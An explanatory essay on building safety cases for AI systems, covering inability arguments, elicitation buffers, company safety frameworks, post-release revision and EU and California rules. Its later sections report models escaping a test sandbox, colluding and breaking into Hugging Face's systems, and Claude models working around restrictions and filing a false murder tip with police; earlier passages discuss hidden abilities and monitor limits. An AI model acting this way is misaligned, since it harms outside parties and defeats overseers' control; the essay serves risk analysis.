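A developer who publishes a model's files has to argue that the model can't do certain things. A safety case lays out such an argument so that others can check it. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies, most of them on adapting the method to AI.

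A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the caustic soda vessel will overflow less than once in 500 years". The evidence consists of facts that people can check, such as failure records for the valve, the sensor and the switch. The argument explains why those facts support the claim. For the vessel, the argument would be the fault tree and a reason to believe the failures are independent. Without that reason, even perfect failure records wouldn't support the claim.

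According to Lee and colleagues, a traditional safety case stays much the same from when engineers validate the plant until somebody changes the design. Developers of language models start with an incomplete list of hazards, so they have to expect their safety case to change.

### The inability argument

An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the claim that a system cannot do the harmful thing. Suppose a company wants to publish a model and worries that criminals could use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The company might argue as follows:

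1. To shut down the hospital with the model's help, criminals would need it to have ability X, here the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws.
2. If the model had X, the company's tests would have revealed it.
3. The tests did not reveal X.
4. Nothing that happens after the tests will give the model X.

If all four premises are true, criminals can't use the model to shut down the hospital. Unknown capabilities cast doubt on every premise except the report of the test results.

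The premise that the tests would have revealed X is the most open to challenge, because a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it was unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models.

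The premise that nothing will add X later fails if somebody builds a better scaffold or fine-tunes the model. Lee and colleagues give an example of the strongest form of this claim, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The developer of an open-weight model needs a claim close to this one. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can rely on the weaker premise that nothing will add X before the next test.

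An unforeseen kind of ability can make the premise that the harm requires X false, even though this premise looks safer because it is about hospitals and criminals. If the model could persuade a hospital employee to give up a password, the criminals wouldn't need to exploit a software flaw, and the conclusion would be wrong even if the tests for X were perfect.

The company would also need an argument for every other serious harm, and a reason to think that its list of harms is complete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a claim of this kind in its case about misaligned models: "Threat modeling is sufficient." Critics can dispute the claim because it is stated openly, but nobody can prove it by testing for the threats already on the list.

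Probability gives a rough idea of how much a failed test is worth. Let h be the probability, before testing, that the model has X, and let s be the probability that the tests would reveal X if the model had it. If the tests never find X in a model that lacks it, the probability that the model has X after the tests find nothing is

h(1 − s) / [h(1 − s) + (1 − h)]

The table takes h to be 30 percent, purely for illustration.

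| Chance that the tests would reveal X | Chance that the model has X after the tests find nothing |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 26% |

To bring the chance down to one in a thousand, s would have to be about 99.8 percent. Nobody can measure s directly, because it depends on methods that the evaluators haven't tried. They can check part of it by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then asking another team to find it. If the team succeeds, that shows only that its methods work against that way of hiding an ability.

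### What developers argue when models pass the tests

In 2024, Goemans and other researchers published a template for an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks unacceptable offensive cyber abilities. According to Lee and colleagues, the template breaks this claim into smaller ones and supports them with capability test results. This differs from older safety engineering, where much of the evidence comes from analysing the design.

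Such a template only works if there are tests that the model fails. By 2026, a model had completed both of AISI's simulated company networks, and researchers using Claude had found the attack on HAWK. A developer of a leading model can no longer honestly report that the model showed no serious hacking ability in tests.

Developers can also argue that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were able to cause it (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (an alignment argument). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists both alongside inability arguments. Each needs its own premises. In Lee and colleagues' example of a control argument, the developer also has to show that nobody will steal the model or modify it to get around the restrictions.

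Lee and colleagues blur this distinction by counting refusal as a limit on a system's capabilities. Refusal is a propensity, so a safety case that treats it as an inability will overstate how well the claim would hold against a determined user.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) expects developers to change their argument about sabotage by AI systems as the risk becomes harder to rule out. An early case may "rely heavily on capability limitations", but later the developer adds internal restrictions, monitoring, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive people. The August *Risk Report* follows this pattern. Its case about misaligned models still begins with a claim about what they could do unnoticed, which is that they are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Most of the other claims are about the models' propensities or the company's safeguards. The report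 acknowledges, among other limitations, that covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Inability arguments have lasted longer for the automation of AI research, but they have become weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for this ability, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey, and METR found that the summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

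METR was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, namely its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. The review reached the right conclusion for the model as people were then using it, but the evidence came too late to inform the decision to release it. The lack of reports is also weak evidence about what the model might achieve with a better scaffold.

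By August, Anthropic's clearest tests of this ability no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An easy test is useful in an inability argument only while the model fails it. If a model can't do one hour of a researcher's work, it almost certainly can't do a month's. Once it passes the one-hour test, evaluators know little about whether it could do a month's work, and they need a longer test. If three people each attempted 40 tasks of 40 hours each to establish how hard the tasks were, they would spend 4,800 hours before any model was tested.

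### The discovery-driven pattern

Lee and colleagues propose a different outline for systems whose hazards nobody can list in advance, which they call the discovery-driven evaluation pattern. The main claim is that a system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. Three arguments support it:

- The controls work. For example, the developer shows that limits on access and on the rate of use hold.
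- The developer understands the risks discovered so far. If a model leaks its hidden instructions, the developer explains the cause and adds a filter that prevents it.
- The remaining risk is small. Tests after the fix show that the leak happens less often than an agreed threshold, within a stated confidence interval.

Evidence in this pattern can come from ordinary and adversarial tests, studies of the model's internal workings that explain a failure, and records of how the developer responded to incidents. The evidence must be recent and reproducible, and must cover the system's uses as completely as possible. The developer keeps looking for new risks and adds what it finds to the safety case.

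The argument from controls, like limits on permissions, can justify some confidence about undiscovered abilities. The other two arguments cover only risks already found. Suppose testers find 12 ways to misuse a model, and the developer fixes them all. Repeated tests can show that those 12 now seldom work, but they give no information about any the testers missed.

The pattern records what is known so far, but it doesn't justify a claim of safety for undiscovered risks that the controls don't limit. For that, the developer would need evidence that few serious risks remain undiscovered. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method that Lee and colleagues don't propose, could provide some. If independent testers make n findings, and n₁ problems appear only once among them, the chance that the next finding will be a new problem is about n₁/n. With 200 findings and 30 problems seen only once,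 the chance is about 15 percent. A fall to 1 percent would suggest that the testers had found nearly everything they were likely to find by their methods, but someone with a new scaffold might still find other problems.

Lee and colleagues' case study, of an AI system that helps score bids for government contracts, uses a pattern that compares the system with the existing human process, so it doesn't test the discovery-driven pattern. At most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment, so there is little experience to draw on.

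### A worked safety buffer

Developers can also allow for incomplete tests with a safety buffer, which has much the same purpose as a safety factor in toxicology. Let D be the dangerous level and E the factor by which better elicitation could raise the measured score of a fixed model. Let t be the time until the next test, and d the time in which the capability of the best new models doubles. The alert level, at which the safeguards begin, is

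A = D / (E × 2^(t/d))

The time horizon is one measure of capability, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports it at both 50 and 80 percent reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 50 percent horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software.

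Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours, that better elicitation could double the measured horizon, and that the developer tests every six months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. Multiplying by 2 for elicitation gives about 6.3, so the developer should set its alert at about 16 hours. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, so this alert would already have gone off.

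| Time until the next test | Alert level if E = 1 | Alert level if E = 2 | Alert level if E = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 41% | 21% |
| 3 months | 56% | 28% | 14% |
| 6 months | 31% | 16% | 8% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

E applies to a single model whose parameters stay fixed while people find better prompts, tools and ways to spend tokens. The 3.6-month doubling time describes that model's successors, so the tenfold gain in capability it implies over a year doesn't apply to a model that has already been released.

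A company deciding whether to release one finished model therefore needs only E. If E is 2, the alert should be at 50 percent of the dangerous level. A company that tests twice a year and relies on each result for every model it trains before the next test needs both factors. If it instead tests every new model before anyone uses it, t becomes the time it needs to prepare safeguards. If preparation takes three months and E is 2, the alert should be at 28 percent of the dangerous level.

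E is the harder number to choose. For an open-weight model, it has to cover every improvement that people will discover for as long as they keep the files. The factors may also overlap, because evaluators test each new model with the tools available at the time, and some of the measured growth may come from better tools. Multiplying the factors would then count that improvement twice and make the buffer larger than necessary.

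### How far to trust the numbers

The doubling time is better established than the horizons. In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the alert in the example between about 14 and 17 percent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the developer had estimated the dangerous level in some other way, such as from the time a real attack takes, an error of that size could use up more than the whole allowance for elicitation.

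Estimates of long horizons are especially uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. If both central estimates are correct, the horizon grew 2.4-fold, while a steady doubling every 3.6 months would have produced 1.6-fold growth. Because companies release models in steps, capability can increase faster over a short interval than the formula allows.

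A buffer also becomes too small if progress speeds up. Cotra says horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. With a doubling time of seven months, the alert in the example would have been at 28 percent, which is now much too high. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment that found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

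Equal ratios of human completion time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. A buffer stated as a ratio is therefore more defensible at 16 hours than at 16 minutes, provided this relationship also holds for tasks longer than those in the data.

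Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real work. He finds that, at 80 percent reliability, estimates based on METR's measurements are 33 times the horizon OpenAI observed internally and 41 times the one Google observed. His objection is strong for messy research projects, and a developer worried about models' ability to do them could be acting far too early. It is weaker for hacking, where attackers often get feedback as quickly as a model does in a benchmark.

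Developers shouldn't apply the 3.6-month figure to unrelated abilities. Epoch AI, a research group, found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A developer setting a buffer for biological knowledge or persuasion would need a separate estimate of growth.

### A margin for an ability nobody measures

The formula needs a measured score and a dangerous level. If nobody measures an ability, there is no figure to take 16 percent of, and a larger safety factor doesn't help. For example, the ability of language models to recommend products is largely unstudied and could have grown tenfold without setting off any alert.

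A developer could tie the buffer to general progress instead. Whenever the time horizon doubled, for example, the developer could give a varied group of testers a month to look for abilities missing from its list. This buffer would determine how often the developer searched, but it would not measure how far the model was from danger. It also assumes that new abilities tend to appear as general ability grows, so it would miss one that came from unusual training data.

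Anthropic once had a partly similar trigger. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, up from three months previously. But the assessments covered only abilities already on the company's list.

The earlier policy had also mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer. Anthropic later disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, because the company couldn't confidently make such predictions with its techniques. It had instead relied on observation and rough predictions, which were less precise than the sixfold figure, and judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly.

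### What developers' frameworks promise

Twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks by December 2025 that set out how they would manage catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the best commitments of all twelve |
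|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and had no process for finding others. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also want companies to keep checking their safeguards after release, because better scaffolds can create new threats even if the model hasn't changed.

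These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practice may differ. A company could search widely for unknown risks without having promised to. The criteria also follow a 2025 framework by Campos and others, and Campos helped score the companies, so the percentages reflect one view of good risk management. The near-zero result on unknown risks is harder to dismiss, because a reader can check whether a company's framework describes a process for finding them.

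Anthropic rewrote its framework two months later, in February 2026. The original version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model.

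The new version also calls for a "strong argument" that risks are low, whereas earlier versions listed the controls required at each level. Anthropic explains that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Such an argument suits unknown capabilities better than a fixed list does, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has broken its word. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

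The new version of the policy partly addresses later enhancements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months covering every model it has publicly deployed, so it reviews older models again even if their parameters haven't changed. The policy sets no numerical allowance for better elicitation. Each report must explain how the company chose which threats to assess, but the policy doesn't require an open-ended search for new kinds of risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the August report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

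Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, according to the company, its models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the revision better reflects the threat that concerns it, and that may be true. But a safety margin protects people only if the dangerous level, D, stays fixed as the measurements approach it. A developer who raises D after seeing the scores can restore the margin on paper without making the model any safer.

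Outside reviewers could judge whether such a change was reasonable, if they could publish their evidence. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see the claim and part of the argument, but have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

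Anthropic's position changed again in the autumn, so the August findings no longer describe it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for laws that would require testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and limit the speed of development. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. During the pause, Anthropic will not release more capable models to the public, but users can still find better ways to use the models it has already released.

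## Revising the hazard analysis after release

Drug regulators have long assumed that trials will miss some side effects. Suppose a medicine harms 1 patient in 10,000 and its maker tries it on 3,000 people before approval. The chance that none of them has the side effect is

(1 − 0.0001)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

The trial will therefore miss it about 74 percent of the time, even if the doctors recognise every case. If a million people then take the medicine, it will harm about 100 of them.

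The same reasoning gives the upper bound of 3/n used earlier for failed tests. If nothing happens in n independent trials, the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible is the rate p at which such a result would have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 participants, that is 1 in 1,000. The company would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-10,000 side effect. One case might not be enough to show that the drug was the cause, because people also have heart attacks and liver failure for other reasons. Patients in ordinary use are also often older than trial participants, and many take medicines that the trial excluded.

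### How regulators find rare side effects

After approval, doctors, patients and companies send reports of suspected side effects to regulators such as the FDA. The reports don't give a rate, since nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Analysts instead compare one drug's reports with everyone else's. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention severe muscle damage, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

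(40 / 1,000) / (500 / 100,000) = 8

A ratio that high is a reason to investigate, usually by checking medical records to see whether patients on the drug have more muscle damage than similar patients who don't take it.

In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting and found that a median of 94 percent of side effects went unreported. The ratio can still be reliable if doctors under-report side effects equally for all drugs, because its numerator and denominator shrink together. It is less reliable after a newspaper story prompts doctors to report one drug's side effects more than those of other drugs.

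Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in August 2001. It could cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys, and the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths in the United States. Similar drugs carry the same risk, but reported deaths per prescription were more than ten times as common with cerivastatin. Twelve of the 31 patients were also taking gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. Bayer had already warned against the combination on the label, but some doctors kept prescribing the two together.

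Much of the danger came from a combination that doctors chose after approval. A language model connected to a new tool presents a similar problem.

### Why harmless conversations are not like trial participants

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a model and none causes a serious incident. The formula gives an upper bound of 3 incidents per 10 million conversations, provided that future conversations resemble past ones. Then somebody discovers a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability and posts it online. If 1,000 people copy the prompt and it works half the time, it succeeds 500 times that day. The 10 million conversations did not reveal this risk because none of them included that prompt.

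Patients, unlike a model's users, don't search for new effects, and one patient's side effect doesn't teach others how to get it.

The formula works better for accidents, where nobody is trying to cause the harm, but the analyst still has to count the right cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, from January, which staff found in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

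Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. Three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, a rate more than 2,500 times higher. All four incidents happened in hacking tests built by one outside partner, where the model had been told it had no internet access but a configuration error had given it some, so neither rate applies to the model in general. An analyst predicting what would happen in the next misconfigured test should count only tests of that kind, which are far fewer.

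### The revision cycle

In 2023, most public work on the risks of advanced AI concerned tests before release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, asked what a developer should do if those tests missed a hazard, or if users later made a safe model dangerous. They borrowed a four-stage process from cybersecurity: prepare, monitor, act, and then recover and learn from the incident. A developer can use the same process to keep a hazard analysis up to date.

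The developer needs information about what the model does, what users are doing with it, and what outsiders have got it to do. The developer's own logs cover only part of this. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company that raises the number of prompts its customers can send each hour, a limit it regards as a commercial detail. The higher limit allows programs that run the model in a loop to work, where previously they stalled after a few minutes. The company learns from newspaper reports that political groups are using such programs to destabilise a small country.

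The developer should decide beforehand which findings will reopen the hazard analysis. The table uses the earlier example of an assistant that reads a business owner's mail and pays bills.

| Finding | Example | What the analyst should redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier upgrades the model | Capability tests, and the settings of the monitoring |
| New tool | The owner connects a web browser | The control diagram, and dangerous combinations of permissions |
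| Wider permission | The payment limit rises from $500 to $5,000 a day | The maximum loss and its severity rating |
| New elicitation method | Researchers publish a scaffold that doubles scores on hacking tests | Every rating that relied on the model failing at something |
| Incident or near miss | The bank blocks a payment to a fraudster | Other ways the same cause could lead to a loss |

A company knows about a new version, tool or permission in advance, so it can finish the new analysis before anyone uses it. It gets no advance notice of a new elicitation method or an incident. Goemans and colleagues describe continual learning, in which a model's parameters would keep changing during use, as a future difficulty. There would then be no new version to trigger a review, so the developer would have to test at fixed intervals or whenever the model's behaviour had changed by a set amount.

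**Deciding.** Somebody needs the authority to restrict the model before everyone agrees on what has gone wrong. If p is the probability that an alert is real, L is the loss that a pause would prevent and c is the cost of pausing, a pause is worthwhile on average when

p × L > c

When a $10,000 pause could prevent a $5 million loss, the company should pause even if only 1 alert in 400 is real. Staff who get blamed for interrupting service but get no credit for preventing accidents will tend to wait for much better evidence. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a company that withdraws a model may lose customers to less careful competitors.

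O'Brien and colleagues list five ways a developer can restrict a model after release: block particular users, limit how often people use it, remove or filter features, prohibit certain uses, or shut it down. In their hypothetical case, the company restores the old hourly limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Shutting down a model that an ambulance dispatcher relies on could itself cause a loss, so developers should agree on backup systems with such customers in advance.

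Before lifting a restriction, the developer has to find the cause of the incident, make a change to address it, and test that change. The developer should also add the incident to the hazard analysis, or the problem may return in the next version of the model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a complete cycle of revision after a limited internal release. OpenAI gave a small number of its staff access to a model trained for very long tasks and saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It also gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access. The new tests are good evidence that the company can now detect those failures, but weaker evidence that it can detect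 failures nobody has seen yet.

### Staged access, hosted models and published weights

Releasing a model in stages limits how many people an unknown fault can affect before someone notices it. Suppose a fault harms 1 user in 10,000, and the developer plans to expand access from 1,000 users to 100,000 and then to 10 million. The first stage has a 90 percent chance of revealing nothing. The second stage will produce about ten cases, and the chance that it produces none is less than 1 in 20,000. If the developer notices those cases and stops, the fault harms about ten people. Releasing the model to all 10 million at once would harm about 1,000, unless the developer stopped the release partway.

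Releasing a system in stages is like treating one volunteer first in a drug trial, and both can miss effects that are slow to appear. Staged release also works poorly against misuse, since the people most likely to find a dangerous ability may not be among the first 100,000 users. A developer can partly correct for that by inviting skilled testers into an early stage.

| | What the developer can observe | What it can withdraw | What it cannot get back |
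|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | A small group whose members it chose | Everything, with few customers affected | Methods that the group has learned |
| General release of a hosted model | Use on its own servers, though far too much for people to read | Accounts, features, speed or the whole model | Answers that users have already saved |
| Published weights | Only what users choose to report | Its own download page | Every copy that people have made |

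O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". A developer can still publish weights in stages. OpenAI released its early model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, with the largest last, and could look for misuse of each before publishing the next. If it had found misuse, it could have withheld the remaining sizes but could not have recalled those already published.

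Hosting a model doesn't guarantee control of it, because a partner may hold a copy of the weights or somebody may steal them. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to be careful about which partners have access to the weights and to use customer contracts to reserve the right to restrict a model.

### OpenAI's models leave their test environment

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated environment during hacking tests and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller account. The main model was for internal research, and OpenAI had no plan to release it, so a hazard analysis that began only at public release would have come too late.

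The models' capabilities were part of the surprise. Everyone involved knew that the models could hack, since the tests measured how well they did it, but the models combined several previously unknown software flaws. They also worked together through channels that OpenAI had not meant them to have, which let them achieve more than any one of them could alone.

Propensity explains why the models used the ability outside the task. The test had 898 problems, and no OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems the models discussed with one another. The models looked for the answers elsewhere, including on other companies' computers, instead of giving up. OpenAI later found that the models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product. The test environment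 had left out those instructions and that software, along with much of the monitoring.

The third part was permissions. The environment was supposed to have no internet access, but it was connected to an internal service that did, so the models had a route to the internet without having permission to use it.

The models first gained unintended access to the internet on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity within days. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and the hacking tests resumed after repairs. The models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert, which led to a wider investigation, came on 19 July, 54 days after the models first reached the internet and 8 days after the break-in began.

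OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring, so the monitoring may work less well against kinds of misbehaviour nobody has studied.

By the time of its August account, OpenAI had isolated its test environments more strictly and required monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in tests and training that involve tool use. It had paused part of its training of new models, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It was also training models to stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the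 alert is false. This rule rightly requires staff to justify continuing, although a fast agent could still do a lot of damage in half an hour. OpenAI hopes eventually to automate shutdown for severe cases.

Other testers had similar trouble that month. According to OpenAI, the UK's AISI detected unusual data transfers during a test of the company's models on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

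### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious events. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

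In a related case on 18 July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a tip about an unsolved murder, falsely suggesting that it had seen someone near the scene. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Anthropic said they "did not rule out form submissions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

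The failure was mostly in the model's permissions. Anthropic had given the model live web access and relied on a list of forbidden actions, which had a gap. Software that let the model read pages but not send anything would have prevented the tip even if no one had predicted it. The model's propensity also mattered, because nothing in the instructions required it to invent a witness. Its capability was unsurprising, since many models can fill in a form.

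In the company's other cases, propensity mattered more than capability. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Some of the models needed technical skills to do this, but those skills were ordinary for models in 2026.

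The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and called the delay unacceptable. According to their records, the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic found the October cases during a review it had started in July. Reviewing old transcripts can find the cause of an incident but can't stop a model from submitting a tip.

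Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Removing access is the stronger measure because it works even if the training doesn't. But models tested without the live web may behave differently when customers give them access to it, so evaluators will need realistic copies of websites or some other way to observe the models.

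### Duties in the European Union and California

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Goemans and colleagues mention its monitoring requirements as an example of a newer post-deployment norm.

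California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Step | Developers that signed the EU code | Large developers under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Monitor models after release and give some outside evaluators access | Publish a framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical incidents |
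| Reopening the analysis | Update the risk report if its conclusions may no longer hold, for example after new tools or a near miss | Report on each new or substantially modified model, and review the framework every year |
| Deciding | Assign responsibility for managing serious risks | Describe their internal governance |
| Withdrawing | Restrict or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable | No specific duty |
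| Reporting incidents | Within 2 to 15 days of becoming aware, depending on the harm | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The EU code follows the revision cycle more closely. A change in tools, further training or more inference compute can be a reason for signatories to update a risk report, so they may have to reopen the analysis before anyone is harmed. If they make the change themselves, they must finish the update before making it. For their most capable models, they generally update the report at least every six months. In California, developers set many of their own triggers for revision in their frameworks, and several of the frameworks examined earlier had no process for finding unknown risks.

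SB 53 does have a useful requirement for models that never reach the public, such as the main model in the OpenAI case. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

Neither set of incident rules clearly covers the 2026 cases. EU signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well, but the duty may not cover a research model that its developer never put on the market. All but one of California's categories of critical incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's models evaded controls,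 but lawyers could dispute whether they used deception. The false murder tip would probably not count as a serious incident under either set of rules, nor would a new elicitation method that had not yet harmed anyone.

The deadlines also start only when the company knows about the incident, so poor monitoring delays them. OpenAI disclosed its case two days after the July alert, well within all the limits, but the models had first reached the internet eight weeks earlier. If what one team noticed in late May had counted as discovery of a reportable incident, a 15-day limit would have expired in June, before the break-in.

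Drug regulators reduce this problem by collecting reports from doctors and patients as well as manufacturers. SB 53 takes a step in this direction by also letting the public report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The Philadelphia police could not have reported the false tip this way even if it had qualified as a critical incident, because they did not know a model had written it until Anthropic told them.
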